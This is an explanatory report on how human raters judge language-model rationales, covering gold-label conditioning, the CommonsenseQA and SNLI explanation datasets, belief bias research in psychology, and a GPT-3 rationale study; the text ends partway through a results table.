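# Gold labels and human ratings of model rationales

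## What is a rationale, and where can the correct answer enter its evaluation?

A language model that answers a question can also write a sentence or two on why the answer is right. Researchers in natural language processing call this text a rationale or an explanation. Since about 2018, they have collected large numbers of rationales from people, trained and prompted models to write them, and paid crowdworkers to rate the results. But a rater who thinks the answer is wrong is liable to mark down the reasoning too, so the score reflects the answer as much as the rationale. Some studies address this by using the answer that the dataset records as correct. They can ask the model to explain that answer, show it to the rater, or do both, and each choice changes what a rating measures.

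In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) identified 65 datasets of human-annotated explanations and sorted them into highlights (the words of the input that matter most), structured explanations and free text. Rationales are free text, and their advantage over highlights is that they can include a fact the question leaves out. Recent work such as *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) also calls them "natural language explanations", or "self-explanations" when the model explains its own answer.

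This report distinguishes three labels. The gold label is the answer a dataset records as correct. The predicted label is the answer the model gives. The stated label is the answer a study presents the rationale as supporting, and it may be either the gold label or the predicted label.

### Two tasks and their rationales

Much of the research on rating rationales uses the same few datasets. One is CommonsenseQA (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a set of 12,247 multiple-choice questions that call for everyday knowledge. Crowdworkers wrote the questions. Each worker received one concept, such as "river", and three related concepts, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its answer and the other two as wrong options. Each question also got two more wrong options. Two other workers then tried the question, and it stayed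 in the set if at least one of them picked the intended answer. The gold label is therefore the option the question's writer had in mind, and one of the two checkers may have chosen a different one.

Two sets of human rationales exist for these questions. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the first, CoS-E, from crowdworkers who saw the question, the options and the gold label. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) published the second, ECQA, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*. Their annotators also saw the gold label, but had to argue against the wrong options as well as for the right one. One question asks whether a frisbee in play is likely to be outside, in a park, on a roof, in a tree or in the air, and the gold label is "air". The CoS-E rationale is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA rationale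 explains that a frisbee is a plastic disc designed for skimming through the air, that it can be outside or in a park at any time, and that the remaining places are possible only after play. CoS-E rationales average about 7 words and ECQA rationales about 50.

Short rationales often contain little information. Rajani and colleagues found the gold answer in 58% of CoS-E rationales. A good reason may mention the answer it supports, but a rationale that only restates the answer gives it away without offering a reason, a problem called label leakage. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021), a study of rationales by the language model GPT-3, includes a clear example from CoS-E. The question is about the result of applying for a job, and the whole rationale is "being employed applying for job".

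The other recurring task is natural language inference. The model is given a premise and a hypothesis and classifies their relation as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes it definitely false, or neutral if the hypothesis might be true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced the standard dataset, SNLI, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has about 570,000 pairs built from photo captions. Workers read a caption and wrote one sentence for each of the three relations. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the gold label is the one that at least three of the five people agreed on, counting the worker who wrote the sentence. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% had no majority.

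*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added rationales to SNLI, again from workers who knew the label. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", the label is entailment and the rationale is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

Camburu and colleagues also noticed that the same rationale can be correct for opposite labels. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and explains equally well why that premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". A rationale therefore has no quality on its own and is always rated against some stated label.

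### Convincing, supportive or true to the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing people find a rationale as a justification of the stated label. Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what led the model to its answer. A rationale can easily have one without the other. In SNLI, the words "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses, and a classifier that never sees the premise still gets 67% of the labels right from such cues. A model could answer "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping" and then write an excellent reason about the premise. Raters would find that reason plausible even though it is unfaithful.

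Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because raters can't see how the model works and wouldn't need the explanation if they could. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use gold labels, because an explanation method has to work on the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. Researchers still have no agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes it as an open validation problem.

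Plausibility does not require a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines it as providing convincing support for the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct. Plausibility does depend on the audience. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

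A narrower quality, label support, is how well a rationale would justify the stated label if its statements were true. Suppose a rationale says that a frisbee is lighter than air and so must be in the air during play. The claim is false, and most readers would find the rationale implausible, but it supports the label "air" well. Disagreement bias occurs when a rater gives a rationale a lower rating because they reject the stated label, not because the rationale supports it poorly. The rater's opinion of the label should not affect a measure of label support. Whether it should affect plausibility is less obvious, since people are harder to convince of something they believe is false.

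### A typical rating task

Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, describe a rating form that is representative of the field. The rater reads the item and first selects the correct label. The form refuses submissions with the wrong one. Below the label stand two rationales, one from the dataset and one from the model, and for each the rater answers the question "Does the explanation justify the answer?" The options and their scores are:

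| Answer | no | weak no | weak yes | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Three people rate each item, and the item's score is the mean of their ratings. If they choose "yes", "weak yes" and "no", the rationale gets (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. The model's score is the mean over 360 items, usually multiplied by 100. This scoring treats the step from "weak no" to "weak yes" as equal to the step from "weak yes" to "yes", which is debatable. The human-written rationales in this study averaged 76, so 100 is not a realistic ceiling.

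Variants are common. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) score the same four options from 1 to 4 in *ZARA*, a method for training small models on their own better rationales. They count a rationale as plausible if its average score exceeds 2.5, which corresponds to 0.5 on the scale above. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had raters choose between two rationales for the same item, and in a separate study had them judge individual qualities such as factuality and label support.

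Raters differ, so studies report an agreement coefficient next to the scores. The plain percentage of matching ratings would flatter them, because people who tick boxes at random also match some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The chance figure is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random across items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than the shuffled ratings, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance. Alpha can also weight a disagreement between "yes" and "no" more heavily than one between "yes" and "weak yes". Two related coefficients, Fleiss' kappa and Randolph's kappa, treat all disagreements alike and differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Randolph's kappa assumes that random raters would use every option equally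 often. With two options, chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and raters who agree 80% of the time score (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Agreement on rationales tends to be modest. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues report alphas between 0.2 and 0.5 for comparisons of paired rationales, which they call low to moderate. Chen and colleagues report Randolph's kappas between 0.36 and 0.60. Bowman and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 for the SNLI labels. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, but they suggest people agree more readily on an answer than on the quality of a reason for it.

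High agreement would not show that the ratings are sound either, because an agreement coefficient cannot detect a bias that the raters share. For example, if three raters all reject an answer and all mark its rationale down to 0 for that reason, they agree perfectly.

### Who gets the gold label

The gold label can enter at two points, and the first is when the rationale is written. Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish explaining the answer a model predicted from explaining the gold answer, regardless of the model. A model that explains its own predictions also explains its mistakes. To produce a gold-conditioned rationale, a model receives the gold label and writes a reason for it, whatever it would have answered itself. Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write rationales this way. Some systems mix the two approaches. For example, a model by Camburu and colleagues learned to explain gold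 labels in training but had to explain its own predictions at test time. The people who wrote the rationales in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI all knew the gold label. Comparing their rationales with a model's self-explanations is therefore unfair unless the model explains the gold label too, or the study leaves out the items the model got wrong.

The second point where the correct answer can enter is the rater's screen, which may show no answer, only the stated label, or both the stated label and the gold answer. Combined with the options at the first point, these make six combinations.

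| The model explains | The rater sees | Can the rater face a rationale for an answer marked wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| its own prediction | no answer | No |
| its own prediction | the stated label | No; the answer may be wrong, but nothing on the screen marks it so |
| its own prediction | the stated label and the gold label | Yes, whenever the two differ |
| the gold label | no answer | No |
| the gold label | the stated label, without the information that it is gold | No |
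| the gold label | the stated label, marked as gold | No; the two are the same |

Only one combination shows the rater a rationale with a notice that its answer is wrong. But disagreement bias can arise without the notice if the rater rejects the stated label, which can happen even when that label is gold.

Hiding the answer from raters has limited effect because the rationale often reveals it. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the SNLI label from the rationale alone, and it was right 97% of the time. A human reader will often be able to guess it too. If raters see only the stated label and don't know that it is wrong, the rationale may persuade them to accept it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even though the prediction was incorrect.

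Studies fall in different places in the table. Chen and colleagues showed raters each item with the model's own answer and rationale, even when the answer was wrong. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues gave the gold label to both GPT-3 and the raters. Marasović and colleagues let the model explain its own predictions but used correct-only evaluation, so raters saw rationales only for items where the prediction matched the gold label. Their form also reveals the gold label in practice, because raters must select it before they can submit. They dropped the selection step for ECQA because they could not train crowdworkers well enough to pick the most likely answer when several were likely.

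Chen and colleagues give one such question in *ZARA*. Danny had a flight to catch and lingered in "an object made for humans to relax in", and the model has to say where he probably was. The options are bathroom, couch, airport, homes and bed. The gold label is "bed", but the model answered "couch". Its rationale was that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in, so Danny might have been in one.

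Chen and colleagues present this as a plausible rationale for an inaccurate prediction. Its claims about couches are true and fit the clue about relaxing. But it doesn't address the flight, which people more often miss by oversleeping in bed, and it gives no reason to rule out "bed". Replacing "couch" with "bed" throughout would produce a rationale for the gold label with the same gaps. Should a rater who has just read that the correct answer is "bed" rate the couch version lower than the bed version? And how should a rater who has seen only the answer "couch" rate the couch version?

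## Why does disagreement with an answer lower the rating of its rationale?

The couch rationale is hard to score because the rater has to express three opinions in one box. The first is about truth, or whether couches are really made for people to relax in. The second is about label support, or whether that fact, if true, is a good reason to answer "couch". The third is about the label itself, or whether Danny was on a couch at all.

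The version with "bed" in place of "couch" is no better reasoned, and its statement is if anything slightly less true, because beds are mainly for sleeping. A rater who considered only truth and support would give the two versions about the same score. Suppose the rater instead chooses "weak yes" for the bed version and "weak no" for the couch version. That is a difference of a third of a point on the usual scale, and since nothing in the reasoning accounts for it, the rater's opinion of the label must have lowered the couch version's score for support.

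Disagreement with an answer can lower the rating of its rationale in at least two ways. The rater may judge the rationale by its answer, which is quicker than judging the reason separately. Or the rater may look harder for faults in a rationale whose answer they reject. Someone who thinks "couch" is wrong goes back to the question, notices the flight and marks the rationale down for leaving it out. The same person might read the rationale for "bed" without noticing that it omits the flight too. The rater can defend the low score because the fault is real, but they checked only one of the two rationales closely.

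Displaying the gold label probably strengthens both tendencies. A rater who sees only the answer "couch" may doubt it, and some raters will talk themselves out of that doubt. Once the screen also shows "bed" as the correct answer, the rater knows "couch" is wrong, and the obvious next step is to look for the mistake in the reasoning. Raters who had no opinion of their own will also reject "couch". In pilot studies, Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed a bias against rationales for labels they disagreed with, but they did not measure it or test this kind of display. The extra effect of the display is an inference from research on the psychology of argument, where related effects have been measured many times.

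### When is the lower rating justified?

A rater who marks down a rationale for a wrong answer may be judging it fairly. If a set of statements guarantees a conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one of the statements must be false. Few rationales guarantee their answer, but if a rationale makes its answer more likely, a wrong answer is still some evidence that one of its statements is false.

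Suppose a rater thinks a statement in a rationale is 80% likely to be true. If it is true, the answer is right 90% of the time, and if it is false, the answer is right 30% of the time. The rater then learns that the answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the statement is true becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

The evidence justifies the large drop from 80% to 36%, but the size of the drop depends on how sure the rater was of the statement beforehand. If the rater had been 99% sure, the same calculation would give 93%. A wrong answer may therefore be the best clue a layperson has that a rationale about drug interactions contains an error, though it gives almost no reason to doubt a familiar claim, such as that couches are for relaxing.

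Whether the drop is a bias therefore depends on what raters are asked to judge. If they judge whether the statements are true, some drop is justified, and it should be largest where they know least. If they judge whether the statements support the label, they have to assume the statements are true, so a drop caused by rejecting the label is a bias. However, learning that the answer is wrong can alert a rater to a real gap in support, as in the flight example. The lower score is then accurate, and the bed version's higher score is the mistake, because that version has the same gap.

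When raters are asked how convincing a rationale is, a lower score from those who disagree with the answer may measure persuasion correctly but reasoning poorly. The question "Does the explanation justify the answer?" could be about either, and raters may well interpret it differently.

### Belief bias

In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Most modern experiments on it follow the design in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Participants were asked to assume that the premises were true, so the question they answered corresponds closely to label support.

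In the first experiment, 24 students each read four passages of about 80 words, written like current affairs articles. Each passage contained two premises, and the students had to decide whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The four conclusions covered every combination of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. For example, one pair of premises was "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive". It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though everyone knows that to be true, because the premises would still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

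Two further experiments repeated the comparison. The percentages are the share of conclusions that students accepted as valid:

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

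In the first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted. A group in the second experiment saw only the premises and showed the same pattern, so the passages did not cause it. The effect also remained in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that students must assume the passage was true and accept only what followed from it, so misunderstanding seems an unlikely cause.

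Belief mattered most for invalid arguments. In the first experiment, believability raised acceptance by 84 points for invalid conclusions and 46 points for valid ones. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. They also considered the possibility that people feel free to go by their beliefs when the premises don't contradict the conclusion, as in these invalid arguments. Under either explanation, raters' agreement with an answer could distort their ratings of its rationale, because a rationale for an everyday question almost never proves its answer and so resembles an invalid syllogism with true premises. The comparison is loose, though, because raters of rationales are not usually looking for proof.

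### Worse reasoning or a stricter standard?

Researchers disagree about whether believing a conclusion changes people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments or only their readiness to say "valid". The usual evidence for a change in ability is that the gap between acceptance of valid and invalid arguments differs between believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the first 1983 experiment, the gap was 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and zero for believable ones, as if students reasoned only about conclusions they doubted.

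Dube, Rotello and Heit used signal detection theory to challenge this reading in 2010. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) review the dispute in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. In signal detection theory, each argument seems more or less strong to a person, who calls it "valid" when its apparent strength passes some threshold. Suppose apparent strength averages 1 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a threshold of −0.5, the person accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 points. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures are 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. The gap widens even though the person's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is unchanged.

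Dube and colleagues concluded that belief affects how readily people call an argument "valid" but not their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Klauer and Kellen contested this in 2011. Trippas and colleagues then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, who had also rated their confidence. Overall, believability did not generally change people's ability to tell the arguments apart. However, the effect of belief varied between individuals and was related to their reasoning ability.

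How the arguments are displayed may matter too. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people had to pick which of two syllogisms was valid. They showed no sign of belief bias when they could see both in full. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. In one analysis in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), people with stronger beliefs about an argument were better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

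If rejecting a label only makes raters stricter, they can still rank several rationales for that label correctly, but comparisons between models with different error rates will be biased. Suppose two models write equally good rationales, and raters give them 0.7 when they accept the answer and 0.5 when they reject it. If raters accept 90% of one model's answers and 60% of the other's, the average scores are 0.68 and 0.62. The more accurate model gets a higher score even though its rationales are no better. If rejection also changes how carefully raters read, even the ranking of rationales for a single label could change.

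### Arguments for the other side

Syllogisms have a clear standard of validity, which rationales lack. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied something closer to a rationale, an argument with one reason and one conclusion. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. Another was that it should be kept because an executed person can't commit another crime.

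Four to six weeks after giving their opinions on seven issues, the 54 participants rated the strength of 14 arguments, one for each side of each issue, on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions defined strength as "the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise" and reminded participants that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion. For the main comparison, Edwards and Smith used only people with fairly strong opinions on an issue. On five of the seven issues, these people rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. The ratings did not differ significantly on the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks.

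Reading times and written thoughts suggest how this came about. On the same five issues, people spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with. When they later listed their thoughts about the conclusions, they raised more objections to the ones they opposed. Edwards and Smith infer that people search their memory for ways to undermine an unwelcome argument but accept a welcome one without doing so. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* also found that people argued against contrary arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically. A rater who notices the missing flight only in the couch version would be showing the same pattern.

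These results cast doubt on simply telling raters to ignore their disagreement with an answer. Raters in *REV* (2022), a study of an automatic measure of rationale quality, were told that the answer could be wrong and that they should ignore this. Edwards and Smith gave a similar warning, but people still gave lower ratings to arguments for the other side.

People care more about the death penalty than about where Danny was sitting. Edwards and Smith found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias, so studies of political arguments may overstate the bias people show on commonsense questions. But the bias doesn't require a personal stake. Trippas and colleagues point out that the beliefs that sway people in syllogism experiments aren't particularly important to them.

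*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments in which Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments for political claims and asked people to rate their quality. Arguments with good evidence scored higher than those with bad evidence, but whether the rater agreed with the claim mattered about three times as much. In the last of three experiments, some of the bad arguments for the left-wing and right-wing positions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with different conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave a higher rating to the version that supported their own side. The content of the sentences can't explain this preference, because they were nearly identical.

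### Belief bias in tests of AI explanations

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) applied this research to AI explanations in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*. They note that time pressure makes people rely more on prior belief, and that crowdworkers have a financial reason to hurry. They were concerned about a common test of explanations in which people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct. If the model is usually right, people can do well on this test by answering the question themselves and ignoring the explanation.

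The main experiment used a strong and a weak model that answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The strong model was right on about 75% of the questions and the weak model on about 15%. González and colleagues had trained the weak model to follow a silly rule, which was to select the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The 123 participants made about 35 predictions each and saw the model's actual answer after each one. González and colleagues treated the first 15 predictions as practice and left them out of the main results.

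Some participants saw only the question and the passage. Others also saw ten highlighted words that one of two methods had identified as important to the model. The first method, gradients, measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word. The second, integrated gradients, adds up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. The table shows how often people's predictions matched the model's answer and the gold answer. A prediction can match both when the model is right.

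| Model | Highlights | Matched the model's answer | Matched the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | none | 45% | 46% |
| Strong | gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Strong | integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Weak | none | 16% | 48% |
| Weak | gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Weak | integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without highlights, people predicting the weak model's answers gave the gold answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the gold answer about as often for the strong model (46%), so they seem to have answered the questions themselves. They did not work out the weak model's rule, even though they saw its real answer after each prediction. Highlights helped a great deal with both models.

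The ranking of the two methods, however, depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better with the strong model, by 84% to 79%, but plain gradients did better with the weak one, by 69% to 58%. A researcher who had tested only the strong model, as was usual, would have recommended the method that was worse at showing how the weak model behaved. González and colleagues also added distracting sentences to the passages, of a kind that fools models more than people. With plain gradients, people's predictions of the strong model's answers then matched the gold answer 60% of the time and the model's actual answer 49% of the time, which suggests that people were relying on their own reading of the passage.

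In a second experiment, 48 people compared highlights from two models and chose the model they thought likely to perform better. When one model was strong and the other weak, they were right 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant. When a medium model, whose answers looked more sensible, replaced the weak one, they were right 85% of the time with gradients and 52% with integrated gradients, which is about what guessing would achieve. Half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison complained of irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% for gradients.

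Nobody in either experiment rated a free-text rationale. The 48% describes how people predict a model's answer when they have little other information, and it can't be converted into points lost on a rating scale. The reversal is more relevant to rationales because it shows that people's knowledge of the right answer can change which explanation method ranks first.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with an AI

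Experiments on AI advice have varied more directly whether the AI agrees with the person, but they mostly measure the effect on the person's decision. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied how people react when an AI confirms or contradicts their self-diagnosis, measuring outcomes such as confidence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. The longer they had spent on their answer, the less likely they were to change it. People with no experience of AI were easily swayed, sometimes from a correct answer to a misleading suggestion.

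A few studies report opinions of the explanations themselves, but without the controls that would isolate disagreement bias. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that some participants preferred explanations they could readily accept given what they already knew or believed. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelling news articles with the help of GPT-written explanations judged the AI partly by how clear it was and partly by how well it matched their own views. This finding is qualitative, so it has no effect size. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using natural-language explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. But the explanations for wrong answers may have been worse, and using an explanation is different from rating it.

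None of these studies had people rate the quality of free-text rationales while controlling whether they accepted the answer. The closest free-text experiment, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), instead measured how rationales change people's opinion of an answer. It used 100 questions, half from CommonsenseQA and half from a similar dataset about social situations, with the gold answer and one wrong option for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of these answers. People rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The comparison ratings, with no argument, came from an earlier study.

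On the CommonsenseQA items, an argument for a wrong option raised that option's average rating by 0.45 points, to 2.86. An argument against the gold answer lowered that answer's rating by 1.08 points, to 3.28. Even an argument for the gold answer lowered its rating, by 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, readers suspect it is less certain than they thought.

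A rationale can influence whether the rater agrees with the label. A strong rationale may persuade the rater to accept a wrong answer, and so avoid the lower rating that disagreement would bring. A weak one may lead the rater to reject the answer and then be marked down for that as well. If raters are asked about the label only after reading the rationale, researchers can't tell whether disagreement lowered the rating or a poor rationale caused the disagreement. A rating form in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) puts these steps in the right order. People first report how convinced they are of a tentative answer, then see the explanation and rate its fluency and factual correctness.

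## What did the GPT-3 study that used gold labels as a control do and find?

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-3 could write rationales as good as those crowdworkers had written for CommonsenseQA and SNLI. In pilot studies, they had trouble judging a rationale fairly when they disagreed with the predicted label. To prevent such disagreement, rather than just record it by asking raters for their opinion of the answer, they had GPT-3 explain the gold label on every item. Raters then judged each rationale as a defence of that label.

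The pilot observation is one sentence in a footnote. The researchers themselves struggled, not crowdworkers, and they report no effect size. They also never ran the study without the control. The observation is therefore only anecdotal evidence of disagreement bias. Still, if researchers who knew about the problem couldn't ignore the answer, crowdworkers who spend about 30 seconds on a pair of rationales probably can't either.

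In the first version of the paper, from December 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues already had GPT-3 explain gold labels. They told raters to treat those labels as correct because some CommonsenseQA answers are subjective. That version doesn't mention the pilots. They added the footnote describing the gold label as a "methodological control" in the revision they published in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Disagreement was evidently a concern from the start, but it is unclear how much the pilots shaped the design and how much they served to justify it afterwards.

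### How the control worked

The study used GPT-3 Davinci, which has about 175 billion parameters. This version had not been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers had to show it what they wanted through examples. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its answer options, the gold answer, the word "why?" and a rationale. The prompt ended with a new question, its options, its gold answer and another "why?", and GPT-3 continued the text.

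One new question was about the state of a person's bladder immediately after peeing, and the gold answer was "empty". GPT-3 wrote "After peeing, the bladder is empty", which is true but only restates the answer. It did better on an SNLI item that the researchers had reworded as a question to answer with true, false or neither. The premise was that a dog carries an object in the snow, the hypothesis was that a dog is asleep in its dog house, and the gold answer was "false". GPT-3 wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep", which explains why the answer is false.

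For each question, Wiegreffe and colleagues drew a new set of examples from a pool of 115 training items, so that the results would not depend on one lucky prompt. GPT-3 did not have to answer the questions it was explaining. When the researchers separately asked it to, it got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items and 46% of the SNLI items right. If raters had judged rationales for its own predictions, about half of the answers they saw would have been wrong.

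The researchers showed every rater the gold label without saying it was gold. On the CommonsenseQA forms, they described it as a selected answer that "may or may not be correct" and said that raters might disagree with it but "should pretend it is correct" when judging the rationale. This asked raters who thought the answer was wrong to set their objection aside, but gave them no new reason to accept the answer. Telling raters that the answer came from the dataset's key might have changed some minds, but the study did not try this.

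The researchers also hid the other answer options to make pretending easier. Some CommonsenseQA questions have several defensible answers, partly because the dataset's creators deliberately collected tempting wrong options. In an appendix, Wiegreffe and colleagues report that they again struggled to judge rationales accurately when they disagreed with the selected answer or thought more than one option was correct. In the earlier example of Danny and his flight, a rater who saw only the answer "bed" wouldn't see "couch" as an alternative, though the clue about relaxing might still bring it to mind. Hiding the options can't help much on SNLI, because raters know that every item has the same three possible labels.

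Hiding the options put ECQA at a disadvantage, because its rationales also include reasons against the wrong options. For a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, the gold answer is "meow" and the ECQA rationale begins "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." One of the wrong options was "see king", but a rater who can't see the options wouldn't know why the rationale mentions a king. The researchers acknowledge that this may have caused a slight bias against ECQA.

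The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They needed a long record of approved work and a passing score on an exam in rating rationales. The first 17 people to take the exam scored between 5 and 14 out of 18 against the researchers' own answers, and the researchers set the pass mark at the median, 11. Raters of SNLI items also needed at least 7 out of 8 on an exam about the inference task, which probably excluded some people who would have disputed SNLI's labels. If removing a rater's work substantially raised the agreement coefficient, the researchers removed it and had someone else rate the items, so the reported agreement is somewhat inflated.

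### GPT-3 against the crowdworkers

In the main comparison, raters saw a question, its gold answer and two rationales, one by GPT-3 and one by a crowdworker, and chose the one that explained the answer better. They could also call the two equally good or equally bad. Three people rated each of 250 items per dataset.

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparison twice. In the first run, the examples in GPT-3's prompts used crowdworkers' rationales from the same dataset. In the second, the researchers replaced these with rationales they had written themselves for the same 115 items.

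| Rationales in GPT-3's prompts | Human rationales from | Preferred the human rationale | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' | CoS-E | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| Crowdworkers' | ECQA | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| Crowdworkers' | e-SNLI | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Researchers' | CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| Researchers' | ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| Researchers' | e-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

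When GPT-3 was given crowdworkers' examples, its rationales beat those in CoS-E but clearly lost to those in ECQA and e-SNLI. When it was given the researchers' examples, its rationales beat CoS-E's by a wide margin, matched ECQA's and came closer to e-SNLI's.

The examples mattered because GPT-3 imitates them, including their faults. When its prompts used CoS-E rationales, it reproduced the dataset's recurring misspelled phrase "rivers flow trough valleys". When raters compared GPT-3's two sets of rationales directly, they preferred the set based on the researchers' examples by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. The second half of the table therefore partly compares two groups of human writers, the few careful specialists GPT-3 imitated and the crowdworkers who were paid to write thousands of rationales.

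Disagreement bias should matter less in this comparison than anywhere else in the study. Both rationales in a pair defend the same answer, so a rater who rejects that answer has the same reason to mark down both. The rater might call them equally bad more often, or read both more suspiciously, but this doesn't obviously favor either writer. This bias matters more when raters score one rationale at a time.

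### Rating the truth before seeing the question

In a second study, raters judged rationales individually, using a form with two stages. They first saw the rationale without the question or answer. They rated it as generally false, sometimes or partially true, generally true, or needing more information to judge, and said whether it was grammatical. They couldn't change these answers after submitting them.

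Raters then saw the question and the gold answer, and said whether the rationale offered any fact or reasoning not already in them. If it did, they said whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer and, if so, whether there was too little, enough or too much of it. In a separate run, the researchers asked raters whether the rationale was acceptable overall.

This order separates two of the opinions that a single rating mixes together. A rater who knows nothing about Danny and reads that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in can only judge whether that is true of couches. Raters can hardly penalise a statement for supporting the wrong answer before they see the question, though Wiegreffe and colleagues don't present the first stage as a defence against disagreement bias. The later judgments lack this protection, and for those the study relies on hidden options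 and the instruction to pretend.

The study measures label support with its question about relevance. This is lenient, since a fact can be relevant to an answer without doing much to justify it. For CommonsenseQA, the measure also excludes rationales that only restate the answer, because raters who found no new information skipped the question. For SNLI, the researchers asked all raters the question.

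The table shows average scores on a scale from −1 to 1 when GPT-3 used the researchers' examples. For a yes-or-no question, an average of 0.5 means about three quarters of the answers were "yes", and 0 means half were.

| Rationales | Factual | Grammatical | New information | Supports the label | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
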